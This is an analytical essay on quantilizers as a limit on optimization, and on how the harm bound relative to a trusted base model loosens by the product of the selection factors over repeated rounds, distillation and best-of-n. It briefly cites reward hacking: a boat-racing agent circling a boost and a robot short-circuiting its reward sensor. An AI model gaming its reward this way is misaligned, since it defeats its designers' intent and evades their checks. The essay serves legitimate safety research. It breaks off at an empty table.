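# Repeated quantilization from the previous policy: what happens to the bound on harm

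## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and what does the guarantee rest on?

A quantilizer picks an option at random from the best-scoring fraction of a distribution that its designers already trust, whereas a maximizer takes the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out the idea in 2015 and presented it at a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society in the paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*.

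Developers steer AI systems by some measurable quantity, such as points in a game or the output of a reward model (a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer), but the quantity usually leaves something out. The harder a system searches for a high score, the more likely it is to land on something its designers never pictured, so quantilization limits the search. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners by circling a single boost forever instead of finishing the race. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives a more worrying case of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

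### The bound

An output is whatever the system produces in one go, such as a plan or a language model's answer. A policy assigns a probability to every possible output. The base distribution, or reference, is the policy that a round of selection draws from. The original model, written π0, is the policy that a developer has checked or has some other reason to trust, and it is the base in the first round. Harm is a quantity, zero or greater, that the score may fail to capture, and expected harm is its average under a policy.

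Taylor suggested that the base might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that applies her idea to language models, describes how to get such a base by training a model on human writing, prompting it with a task and sampling its answers.

To build a q-quantilizer, rank all outputs by score and go down the list from the top until the outputs passed account for a share q of the base's probability. Then sample from that slice alone, in the proportions that the base gives. Everything inside the slice becomes 1/q times likelier than before, and everything below it gets probability zero. An output that straddles the edge receives whatever probability remains. With three possible outputs and q = 0.1, the rule works out as follows (own arithmetic):

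| Output | Score | Probability under the base | Probability under the 0.1-quantilizer | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| B | 2 | 15% | 50% | 3.3 |
| C | 1 | 80% | 0% | 0 |

The probability ratio in the last column is how many times likelier the output has become. It never exceeds 1/q, which here is 10, and the whole guarantee follows from that fact. Write b(y) for the base's probability of an output y, Q(y) for the quantilizer's, and h(y) for the harm that y does. Then:

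Q(y) ≤ b(y)/q for every output y,

so Σ Q(y)·h(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(y)·h(y).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most the base distribution's expected harm divided by q. The second line requires h to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

Suppose π0 causes a given severe harm in one output in a million. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer causes it in at most one output in 100,000 (own arithmetic). The expected number of cases in a million outputs is then at most ten, compared with one for π0. At q = 0.01 the bound rises to one in 10,000. At q equal to one in a million it reaches 1, and the theorem no longer limits the harm (own arithmetic).

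### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizers "maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint". She stated this result in the title of a September 2015 post, which is listed in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*. The constraint requires a policy's expected harm to be at most 1/q times the base's for every possible non-negative harm.

A policy meets that constraint exactly when it makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. The two-line proof above shows that every such policy meets the constraint. For the converse, suppose a policy makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, and consider a harm that only this output causes. The policy's expected harm is then more than 1/q times the base's, so the constraint fails. If the base never produces the output, the base's expected harm is zero, while the policy's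 can be arbitrarily large.

A quantilizer earns the highest score possible under a cap on every ratio. It does this by raising the probability of the best output to its cap, then that of the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

A maximizer fails the test badly. If its highest-scoring output is a harmful one that π0 produces once in a million draws, the maximizer produces it every time. Carey points out that some methods that mix imitation with optimization share this flaw. A system that picks the action with the highest sum of a score and a human-likeness bonus still puts all its probability on one action, and the base distribution may have given that action almost none.

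The developer builds the quantilizer from a base, a score and a value of q, without specifying the harm function h. The bound therefore holds for every harm at once, including harms nobody has thought to list, whereas a safety filter protects against the harms its builders had in mind. If π0 leaks private data in one output in a million and gives dangerous medical advice in one in 50,000, the 0.1-quantilizer does the first at most once in 100,000 outputs and the second at most once in 5,000 (own arithmetic).

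The same reasoning covers an old objection to agents that settle for good enough, namely that such an agent might build a maximizer to do its work. Handing the job over is itself an output, so if the base almost never does it, MIRI argues, a quantilizer will seldom do it either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises a related doubt. It observes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds successors. MIRI's reply only partly meets this doubt, because the cap limits how often the agent builds a dangerous successor, relative to the base, but does not constrain how the successor chooses.

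### What the base has to supply

The guarantee limits the harm rate only relative to that of the base policy, π0, so it is weak if π0 often does the harm. If π0 did the harm once in a thousand outputs, a 0.1-quantilizer could do it up to once in a hundred. If π0 did it once in ten, the bound would permit it every time (own arithmetic). To guarantee a harm rate of at most r after one round, a developer needs a base policy whose rate is at most q times r.

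*Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A randomly picked apple is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected each one. But somebody has to know that most of the heap is good, and the essay raises the question of where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. It also describes the quantile as "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk". The gain in score is noticeable immediately, but the extra harm, if it is rare, may go unnoticed for a long time.

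"Safe on average" is also a stronger condition than it sounds, because the average includes disasters. A harm a thousand times as bad as the one in the running example, at a rate of one in a billion, adds as much to expected harm (own arithmetic), and ordinary testing would be unlikely to find it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a case where the base is a language model, and a prompt for a good person's plans may produce the plans of someone who only thinks he is good. One commenter on the post expected the trade-off in choosing q to matter less than the possibility that the training distribution was never safe. That seems right, because no choice of q makes an unsafe base distribution safe.

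Carey's analysis shows that the guarantee has a second condition, which is that benefits missing from the score must be limited. He splits true performance into the explicit score and a hidden remainder, and assumes only that the hidden part averages at least −k across the demonstrations (his base). If the hidden part can only subtract, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. If it can also add without limit, the guarantee fails. Suppose that the top-scoring tenth of the base's outputs each conceal a loss of 100, and another tenth each conceal a gain of 100. The base's hidden average is zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer takes only the first tenth and loses 100 every time. With larger numbers in place of 100, the loss can grow without limit while the base's average stays at zero (own arithmetic). The running example avoids this problem because it counts how often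 a severe harm occurs, and a frequency cannot fall below zero or be offset by benefits elsewhere.

The guarantee also depends on whether the system quantilizes each decision separately or the whole sequence at once. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A system that quantilizes two successive decisions separately, each at q = 0.1, can make a particular pair of actions 10 × 10 = 100 times likelier than the base would (own arithmetic). If the harm comes from the combination, the single-decision bound of 10 does not cover it. Quantilizing the whole sequence as one output fixes this. This growth happens within one deployment with a fixed base, and is separate from growth caused by replacing the base.

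Carey tested the method in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward but earned its explicit score by leaning forward. His quantilizers learned by imitating only the best-scoring human demonstrations, and he compared them with a system that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the score. The maximizing agent gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it on true performance. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the guarantee applied.

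None of this contradicts the theorem, which limits the harm but doesn't guarantee any improvement over the base. Carey names two gaps between theory and practice: his quantilizers had only samples from the base, and a neural network can only approximate the distribution that the theorem describes. In pinball, the deep network also had little data to imitate, since the top tenth of the 380 recorded trajectories is only 38 (own arithmetic).

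### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

GreaterWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but language model developers do use two closely related methods.

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the base, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n, derives the exact probability of each output. It equals the base's probability times a sum of n terms, where each term is the chance that the other n − 1 draws don't beat the output. No term can exceed 1, so no output becomes more than n times likelier (own arithmetic). Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer, and the probability in the running example rises to at most one in 100,000.

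The probability of harm nearly reaches the ceiling when the harmful output also has the highest score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses a version with a learned safety filter and constructs a case in which a rare unsafe output passes the filter and has the highest learned reward. The procedure then returns that output whenever it is among the draws. With ten draws and a one-in-a-million chance on each, the probability of returning it is 9.99996 in a million, just below the ceiling of ten in a million (own arithmetic).

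A 0.1-quantilizer always picks from the top tenth of outputs, while best-of-10 does so about 65% of the time and picks from the bottom half roughly once in a thousand tries. On a scale from 0 for the worst-ranked output to 100 for the best, the quantilizer averages 95 and best-of-10 about 91 (own arithmetic, assuming no ties). This order follows from the optimality theorem, since both rules obey the same cap.

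The KL penalty works during training. KL divergence measures how far a new policy π has moved from a base b:

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/b(y)).

The KL divergence of the new policy from its base is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the base's, taken over the new policy's outputs and measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree. For a 0.1-quantilizer with no output straddling its cutoff, it is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. For best-of-10 with no tied outputs, it is only about 1.40 nats (own arithmetic), because best-of-10 spreads its probability over more of the base's outputs. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a closed form for the best-of-n distribution and uses it to bound this divergence in general.

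A developer who trains with a KL penalty rewards the policy for its average score and charges it β times its KL divergence from the base, so that training maximizes

average score − β · KL(π‖b).

The larger β is, the less the policy departs from the base to raise the score. The penalty applies to the average log ratio between the two policies' probabilities and does not limit the ratio for any single output, so a small KL divergence is a weaker assurance against rare harms than the quantilizer's cap.

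### Why a developer would change the base

All of these methods can only favour outputs that the base already produces, and the good ones may be very rare. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) shows that ln(1/ρ)/p samples are enough for best-of-n to return something from a target set with probability at least 1 − ρ, where p is the base's probability of the set. The paper proves this for a particular score, the model's own likelihood, but the sample-counting step works for any target set that outscores everything else. To reach 95% confidence, a target that the base hits once in a thousand draws needs about 3,000 samples, and a target at one in a million needs about 3 million (own arithmetic). The system has to draw this many samples again for every answer.

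*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also argues that quantilizing a language model gains little selection for the computation it uses. Ten draws give a selection of one in ten, or about 3.3 bits, and a million draws give about 20 bits (own arithmetic). The post concludes that a developer might do better to train a bigger model for longer.

A developer can reduce the number of draws needed to find an excellent answer by refreshing the base. They run one modest round of selection, train a model to imitate the results, and use that model as the base for the next round. An excellent answer that came up once in a thousand draws may now come up once in a hundred, so finding it takes a tenth as many draws. A commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposed something close to this, feeding a model's own outputs back into its training data so that the quality of its ordinary good work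 rises over time. He raised the question of whether that would be safer than demanding superhuman work directly, and wrote "I don't know". The post's author replied that it did seem better but was not much reassured, since a smooth path might well lead from a median human to a very dangerous model. Each round's guarantee bounds harm only relative to that round's base, and a rare harm can become more common along with the rare good answers. The bound relative to the original base can therefore loosen by the product of the divisors from every round.

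## What happens to the guarantee when each round selects from the previous round's output?

Round 1 quantilizes π0 at q1 to produce π1, round 2 quantilizes π1 at q2 to produce π2, and each later round takes the latest policy as its base.

### The product rule

Round 1 makes no output more than 1/q1 times as likely as it was under π0. Round 2 makes no output more than 1/q2 times as likely as it was under π1. For any output y, the two caps combine:

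π2(y) ≤ π1(y)/q2 ≤ π0(y)/(q1·q2).

Every further round adds a divisor, so after T rounds

πT(y) ≤ π0(y)/(q1·q2·…·qT) for every output y.

Multiplying by the harm h(y) and adding over all outputs gives the bound on harm, just as it did for a single round. The expected harm of πT is at most the expected harm of π0 divided by the product of all the q's. In the running example, with q = 0.1 in every round, the numbers are these (own arithmetic):

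| Round | Largest ratio to that round's base | Largest ratio to π0 | Bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 1,000,000 | none |

The theorem still holds in round six, so π6 does the harm at most ten times as often as π5. But nobody checked π5. The developer knows only that its rate is at most one in ten, so the bound on π6's rate is 1, which any policy would meet.

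Gentler selection keeps the bound useful for more rounds, but it eventually becomes vacuous. In the running example, this happens after 20 rounds if each round keeps the top half of its base, and after 132 if each keeps the top 90%. A developer who plans ten rounds and wants a total factor of at most 10 has to keep about the top 79% each time (own arithmetic).

This derivation doesn't depend on the score, so the cap still holds if the developer retrains the reward model between rounds or picks the second score after reading the first round's outputs. However, every round needs a cap. Some methods that mix imitation with optimization have none, including training schemes that alternate between the two, according to the forum post *when to use quantilization*. A round without a cap contributes an unlimited factor to the product, so the caps in the other rounds can't bound the total.

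### Which outputs survive

A sharper result holds for exact selection from a continuous base, meaning one in which no single output has positive probability, so none straddles the cutoff. Quantilizing such a base discards most of it and scales up the rest. Round 1 keeps a slice that holds a share q1 of π0's probability, so sampling from π1 is the same as sampling from π0 and discarding every draw outside the slice. Round 2 keeps a share q2 of what remains, which is a share q1·q2 of π0's probability.

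After T rounds, πT is π0 conditioned on an event of probability q1·q2·…·qT. Each surviving output is 1/(q1·q2·…·qT) times as likely as under π0, and all other outputs have probability zero. The scores determine which outputs survive, but not how much more likely those outputs become.

Suppose π0 gives equal probability to a million outputs, one of which is harmful. Six rounds at q = 0.1 reduce these to 100,000 outputs, then 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and finally one. If the harmful output ranks in the top tenth every round, it is the only one left. If it falls outside the top tenth in any round, its probability becomes zero and no later round can restore it. The bound has to allow for the first case, in which the probability of harm rises from one in a million to 1.

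When outputs are few and common, the factor by which an output's probability grows can be smaller than the product. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, one round at q = 0.1 leaves A and B, and a second round with the same score leaves only A. A's probability rises from 5% to 100%, a factor of 20, while the maximum under the product rule is 100 (own arithmetic). The probability of a rare output can grow by a larger factor, and severe harms are usually among the rare outputs.

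### One score or several

If the score never changes, T rounds give exactly the same policy as a single quantilizer whose q is the product of the separate q's. For example, two rounds at 0.1 select the top tenth of the top tenth, which is the same as one 0.01-quantilizer, with a cap of 100.

With one score, repeating the selection does no extra damage. The final policy is still a quantilizer of π0, and no other policy with a cap of 100 can score higher. In the terms of *When to use quantilization*, quantilizers with different caps give the best available trade-offs between the score and guaranteed harm, and each round moves the developer to a higher score and a looser bound on harm. The danger is that the developer takes the cap to be 10, from the latest round, when the cap relative to the checked model is 100.

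Changing the score between rounds changes which answers survive but not the factor in the bound. Suppose a developer first selects the longest tenth of a model's answers, then decides they are too long and selects the shortest tenth of what is left. The survivors are the answers between the 90th and 91st percentiles of length. Reversing the order leaves the answers between the 9th and 10th percentiles, and selecting the longest tenth twice leaves the longest 1%. In all three cases each surviving answer is 100 times as likely as under π0, so the bound on harm is the same (own arithmetic).

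The two developers' gains in score differ. The one who selected for length twice ends at an average of the 99.5th percentile of length. The one who selected for length and then for brevity ends at about the 90.5th, which is a poor result whether the goal was length or brevity. There can be good reasons to change a score, such as correcting a fault in the old one, but the correction loosens the bound by as much as any other round with the same q.

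### Counting selection in bits

The divisors multiply across rounds, so their logarithms add. A round that keeps a share q of its base applies log2(1/q) bits of selection, where one bit means halving the base. At q = 0.1, each round applies 3.32 bits and six rounds apply 19.93 bits.

The rarity of a harmful output can also be measured in bits. An output that π0 produces once in a million draws has a depth of log2(1,000,000) ≈ 19.93 bits, so six rounds at 0.1, which add 3.32 bits of selection each, exhaust the bound. Before that point, the harm rate is at most one in 2^k, where k is the harm's depth minus the bits of selection so far. For example, rounds at 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1 add up to 1 + 6.64 + 3.32 ≈ 10.97 bits. That leaves about 9 bits, so the harm rate is at most one in 500 (own arithmetic).

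The guarantee fails first for common harms. After three rounds at q = 0.1, the bound no longer limits any harm that π0 does once in a thousand outputs or more often. It still limits a one-in-a-million harm to one in a thousand, and it gives some protection against a one-in-a-billion harm until the ninth round (own arithmetic). A developer who can tolerate the one-in-a-million harm at a rate of one in 10,000 can use 6.64 bits of selection in total, however they are divided among rounds, which is two rounds at q = 0.1.

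### The best-of-n version

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the factors of n multiply from round to round, as the factors of 1/q do. If the score doesn't change, two rounds give exactly the same distribution of scores as one round of best-of-n². Let F be the chance that one draw from the base scores no higher than some output y. The best of n independent draws scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability F^n. The second round keeps the best of n such winners, which raises this to the power n again, giving F^(n²).

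Best-of-n from a best-of-n policy is therefore best-of-n². More generally, *BOND* states that M rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^M on the original base. With n = 2 and M = 10, that is best-of-1,024. This works like a knockout tournament in which 1,024 entrants play ten rounds of two-player matches and the winner is the best of the whole field.

In the running example, ten rounds of best-of-2 raise the bound from one in a million to 1,024 in a million. If the harmful output has the highest score, its actual probability is about 1,023 in a million. After twenty rounds the bound has grown by a factor of 1,048,576 and exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability. The actual probability in that worst case is about 65% (own arithmetic).

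Each round looks modest when compared only with the policy before it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from its own base at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which for best-of-2 is two-thirds in every round. But against a draw from π0, the tenth policy can win 1,024 times out of 1,025 (own arithmetic).

The average amount of selection, measured by KL divergence, is even more misleading. The same paper proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from its base is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. This formula is nearly exact when individual outputs are rare: if none has a probability above δ, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-2, the formula gives 0.28 bits, compared with the cap of 1 bit. Ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024 from π0, for which the formula gives 8.6 bits. That is close to the cap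 of 10 bits and far more than the 2.8 bits obtained by adding up the ten rounds (own arithmetic). Adding the averages underestimates the total because later rounds concentrate on the outputs that earlier rounds already favoured. Caps can be multiplied across rounds because they hold for every output.

*BOND* turns the identity into a training method with a moving base, and lists not having to choose the total N in advance as an advantage. The factor relative to π0 is therefore not chosen in advance either, and it keeps growing for as long as training continues.

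### Rounds and steps

Caps also multiply within a single task, even with the base fixed, when a system quantilizes each action separately. Over H actions the factor is (1/q)^H, so at q = 0.1 six actions make the bound in the running example uninformative. If each of T rounds quantilizes H actions separately, the factor can reach (1/q)^(H·T). At q = 0.1, three actions per round over two rounds give a factor of a million (own arithmetic).

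Taylor worked through an example with two games, in each of which a player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base picks numbers uniformly. A system that keeps the top 12.5% in each game separately always plays two numbers above 0.875. If all the harm lies in those pairs, the system does 8 × 8 = 64 times as much harm as the base. A system that keeps the top 12.5% of pairs plays any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5, and does 8 times as much harm as the base. It also earns less, about 1.67 on average against 1.875 (own arithmetic).

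Quantilizing each action separately preserves the bound on harm if the harms of the actions add up. Each action's expected harm is then at most 1/q times the base's, and so is the total. Taylor thought this assumption dangerous and gave an example. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base decides by flipping a fair coin. A computer somewhere records a 1 for each sale and a 0 for each purchase, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, the result is a catastrophe, even though each trade was at most twice as likely as under the coin. Quantilizing each trade separately would not produce that file, but any rule that only checks the trades one at a time would allow it.

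Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, generalized the additive case to tasks where an action changes what happens next, in work that *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) extends. Her setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system moves between a finite number of states and its action affects which state comes next. Each state carries a known reward and an unknown penalty of zero or more. A reference policy plays the part of the base, and the only thing known about the penalties is that their average under this policy is at most 1. A "quantilal" policy is the one that does best when an adversary chooses the penalties. Kosoy shows that it maximizes

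average reward − η · (largest ratio of state visits),

where η sets how much the penalties matter. The ratio compares how often the new policy and the reference policy visit a state, with later visits counting for less.

The gain over the sequence bound is large. If the reference policy spends one step in a million in a dangerous state, and the new policy visits no state more than ten times as often, it spends at most one step in 100,000 there, however long the task is (own arithmetic). The policy is also practical to compute, at least in theory. When rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, it can choose actions based only on the current state, and Kosoy gives a method that finds an exact solution in polynomial time.

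All of this assumes that each state has a fixed harm and that harm adds up over visits. The trading example violates this assumption unless each state includes the whole record of past trades, which makes the number of states enormous. Even when the assumption holds, the bound weakens with each round. If a developer takes the new policy as the next reference, the visit ratios multiply just as the probability ratios did, so six rounds with a cap of 10 again allow a factor of a million.

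### Demski's recursive quantilizers

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that deliberately repeats quantilization to address the problem of where a trusted base comes from. If nobody can write one down, a system could learn it. But learning is itself a search that can go wrong, so one would want to quantilize that search too, which again requires a trusted base. In Demski's design, the process supplies its own inputs.

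His version in *Recursive Quantilizers II* selects among question-answering systems. Besides answering ordinary questions, each system can propose a safe distribution of question-answering systems to select from and a way to score them. People provide the first distribution and the first score, and a quantilizer uses them to produce a new distribution of systems. Two systems are then sampled independently from it, one to provide the score for the next stage and the other to provide the base distribution. A model learns to imitate the result with less computation, and the process repeats until further stages change nothing. No system grades itself, and human feedback always shapes the first stage, though later stages can interpret that feedback less literally.

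Demski then raised the objection himself. If the probability of catastrophe under the safe distribution is at most c, then after one quantilization it is at most c/q. The recursive design quantilizes repeatedly, so the bound, as he put it, "gets worse and worse until we have no bound at all". He called this a naive reading, but it is correct for a process that always draws from its own last output, because the product rule gives a bound of c/q^T after T stages.

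His own design differs from that process because a sampled system proposes the next base. It may propose anything, including outputs that π0 never produces, so no cap ties the later stages to π0. If a sound system always proposes a base with risk c, and one bad system among the two samples is enough to spoil the next stage, then the risk at each stage is at most twice the risk at the stage before, plus c/q. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, the bound is one in 100,000 after the first stage, about one in 100 after ten, and exceeds 1 after seventeen, where it no longer limits the risk (own arithmetic). This growth is slower than a tenfold increase per stage, but the calculation depends on the generous assumption that sound systems never propose a worse base than the people did.

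Demski sketched a more hopeful account, in which each stage becomes better at recognizing catastrophes, so the later risks shrink and their sum stays negligible. He could not see how to show that they would shrink enough. The doubling makes his doubt more serious. Each new system has two parents, so the first stage's risk would double each time even if later stages added no risk of their own. For the inherited risk to fall, a stage would have to recover from a single bad input more than half the time (own arithmetic).

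Demski expected no such recovery. He wrote that the process has no built-in way to correct errors. One poor score, picked by chance, leads to the selection of a poor system, which then supplies a poor score or a poor base to later stages. Values can drift this way without anything optimizing for the drift. A quantilizer relies on random choices from its base being mostly harmless, but here those choices are dangerous. He thought the process would be safe only inside a "basin of attraction", where each stage repairs the errors of the one before, and the first distribution would have to land there with very high probability.

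He had a further reason to doubt that it would. The process needs a system that fits the human feedback closely, and q has to be small because such systems are rare. But for every system that fits the feedback and has the intended values, there should be many that fit it badly and have different, equally coherent values. If those make up a larger share of the base than q, then c is larger than q, and the bound c/q exceeds 1 before any repetition begins. For example, if q is one in a million and one draw in a thousand is a harmful system, the bound is 1,000 (own arithmetic).

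Demski did not regard either problem as fatal, and in the comments he suggested repairs, such as sampling only systems close to the current one. Still, he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong place to start. Another commenter thought that any safety argument of this kind needs some property that is preserved each time a system changes itself or builds a successor. Quantilization does not preserve "harm at most c", since a base that satisfies it guarantees only a bound of c/q for the policy that replaces it.

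## Can the actual harm reach the worst-case bound, or exceed it?

Exact selection can reach the worst-case bound but never exceed it. However, developers usually train a model to imitate the selected outputs, and that model can exceed the bound in a single round.

### Realized factors

The realized factor of a round is the amount by which one particular harm grew in it. If H0 is π0's harm rate and g1, g2, …, gT are the realized factors of T rounds, the final rate is

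HT = H0 · g1 · g2 · … · gT.

A quantilizer's realized factor is the share of the base's harm that lies inside its slice, divided by q. At q = 0.1 it is 10 if the slice holds all the harm, 5 if it holds half, 1 if it holds a tenth and 0 if it holds none. Three rounds of the running example can end very differently (own arithmetic):

| How the scores treat the harmful outputs | Realized factors | Harm rate after three rounds |
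|---|---|---|
| They always score highest | 10, 10, 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Score and harm are unrelated | 1, 1, 1 | 1 in a million |
| They fall below the top tenth in round one | 0 | 0 |

Only the case in the top row reaches the bound. If half of the remaining harm survives at every cut, each of the three cuts multiplies the rate of harm by 5, and the rate ends at one in 8,000.

The factors of 1 in the middle row are averages. When a harm covers many outputs, each round removes nine-tenths of them and makes the rest ten times likelier, so the total stays the same. A harm that consists of a single output has a one in ten chance of surviving each round. It has a one in a thousand chance of surviving all three, in which case its rate is one in a thousand. Otherwise its rate is zero. If π0 had 5,000 separate single-output flaws, about five would survive all three rounds, each a thousand times likelier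 than before (own arithmetic).

### Which case to expect

A useful score tends to be higher for better outputs, so harm may well fall as the score rises over most of its range. Harm is usually concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs. For example, most outputs might be ordinary and have modest scores, a smaller group might be well made and score higher, and a very small group might score highest by exploiting a flaw in the score. If q is too large, the quantilizer returns mostly mediocre work, and if q is too small, it returns only outputs that exploit the flaw. A well-chosen q returns mostly well-made outputs. Repeating the process undoes this choice, because each round at q = 0.1 cuts the surviving share of π0 to a tenth of what it was. For some scores, only harmful outputs score well, and then no value of q helps.

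Harm can therefore fall before it rises. Suppose π0 makes careless mistakes, which score badly, in 100 outputs per million, and exploits a flaw in the score in one per million. Round one at q = 0.1 removes the careless mistakes and raises the exploits to 10 per million, so total harm falls from 101 per million to 10. Total harm then rises to 100 per million in round two and 1,000 in round three (own arithmetic), so the fall in round one is not evidence that exploits have become rarer.

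There is reason to expect harmful outputs to score highest when the harm comes from a fault in the score itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that sometimes observe a reward different from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They point out that in such cases the agent prefers exactly the corrupt states, which would be very unlikely if the corruption were random.

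They also show that a single round of selection can limit the loss. Their agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward passes a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the agent falls short of the best possible reward by at most about 0.06 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize observed reward can lose nearly everything. But this protection depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones. The threshold in this example may let through as few as 3.2% of all states. A second round that kept the 3.2% of those with the highest observed reward would leave about 0.1% of the original states, all of which could be corrupt (own arithmetic).

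*Quantilizers and Generative Models* takes the more pessimistic view that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful. This is a reasonable guess about harms that require skill, such as a convincing deception, but it is too strong as a general rule because the careless mistakes above disappear as the score improves.

A discussion under *when to use quantilization* considers a school that hires at random from teachers whose pupils pass some threshold on a test. The method works best when the pool contains a fixed amount of "counterfeit performance", but teachers can respond to the test, and then nothing guarantees that the amount stays limited. Exact quantilization of a fixed π0 doesn't have this problem because it only filters what π0 already produces. A model that learns from what each round selects may produce new kinds of counterfeit, which the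 next round then selects.

### Saturation

If an output has probability p under π0, its probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/p, no matter how many rounds follow. This limit, called saturation here, is why the probability of the common output A grew only 20-fold in the earlier three-output example.

Saturation gives almost no protection with long texts. If each of 100 words has a one-in-two chance given the words before it, the whole text has a probability of about one in 10^30. At q = 0.1, saturation would not limit the growth of that probability more than the product rule does until round 31 (own arithmetic). Harm also rarely depends on one exact text. Dangerous medical advice can be worded in countless ways, so its total probability can become high while each wording stays rare.

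### What happens when a model has to learn the selection

Distillation, or training a model to imitate the output of a selection procedure, introduces errors that exact selection doesn't have, some of which come from using a finite sample. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 outputs from π0 and keeps the best 100 as training examples. The chance that the sample contains a one-in-a-million harmful output is about 0.1%. If it does, and that output is among the best 100, it makes up 1% of the training examples, which is 10,000 times its rate under π0. Averaged over all possible samples, the output is still at most 10 times as common as under π0, but an unlucky run can reach 1,000 times that limit even if the model copies its examples perfectly (own arithmetic).

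The model won't copy them perfectly. Total variation distance measures the error as the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one set of outputs. Let ε be the largest distance, in any round, between the exact quantilizer and the model that imitates it, and let harm run from 0 to 1. Replacing the quantilizer with the model can then add at most ε to the expected harm, so

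Ht ≤ Ht−1/q + ε.

At q = 0.1, three rounds give

H3 ≤ 1,000·H0 + 100ε + 10ε + ε.

Later rounds multiply the error from round one by 100, the error from round two by 10, and leave the last one alone. In the running example the bounds are as follows (own arithmetic):

| Learning error ε in each round | Bound after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
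| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.021% | 0.21% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 11% | none |

An error of one part in 100,000 doubles the bound, and developers can't easily show that the error is that small. Imitation training reduces the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the model, and Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half that divergence. A divergence of 0.01 nats allows a total variation of up to 7%. To guarantee 0.001% this way, the developer would need a divergence of at most 2 × 10^−10 nats (own arithmetic).

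These bounds describe the worst case, in which every error falls on harmful outputs that then score highest in every later round. Errors may just as well reduce the harm, but selection carries only those that happen to score well into the next round.

Two protections from the exact case also disappear when the model is learned. The model can produce a harmful output that π0 never produces, and later rounds can make it more likely. The limit on how much harm a single output can do matters too, because without one, even a tiny learning error could add unlimited harm.

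### A bell-curve example

Suppose the scores of π0's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An output is harmful if it scores above 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws from π0. Each round keeps the top-scoring tenth of outputs. For π0, that tenth starts at a score of 1.28 and averages 1.755.

Exact selection keeps all the harm in every round. A developer could instead train each round's model to produce a new bell curve. The simplest approach centres the curve on the average of the selected outputs and keeps the original spread. Another also changes the spread to match that of the selected outputs.

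Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SN-EDA*, a paper on search methods of this type, give the formulas for refitting. If z is the cutoff and λ the average of the selected slice, both in standard deviations, each round moves the centre up by λ standard deviations and multiplies the variance by

c = 1 + zλ − λ².

For the top tenth, c is 0.169, so the standard deviation falls to 41% of its previous value in every round. Each step is also 41% as long as the one before, so the sum of the steps approaches but never exceeds λ/(1 − √c) = 2.98, well short of 4.75.

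*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) describes another variant, which measures the spread of the selected outputs from the old centre instead of the new one. It underlies CMA-ES, a widely used search method that normally takes smaller steps than the full ones assumed here. The selected outputs are far from the old centre, so the spread grows by a factor of 1.8 per round. The four procedures give these results (own arithmetic):

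| What each round produces | Average score after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Harm rate after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
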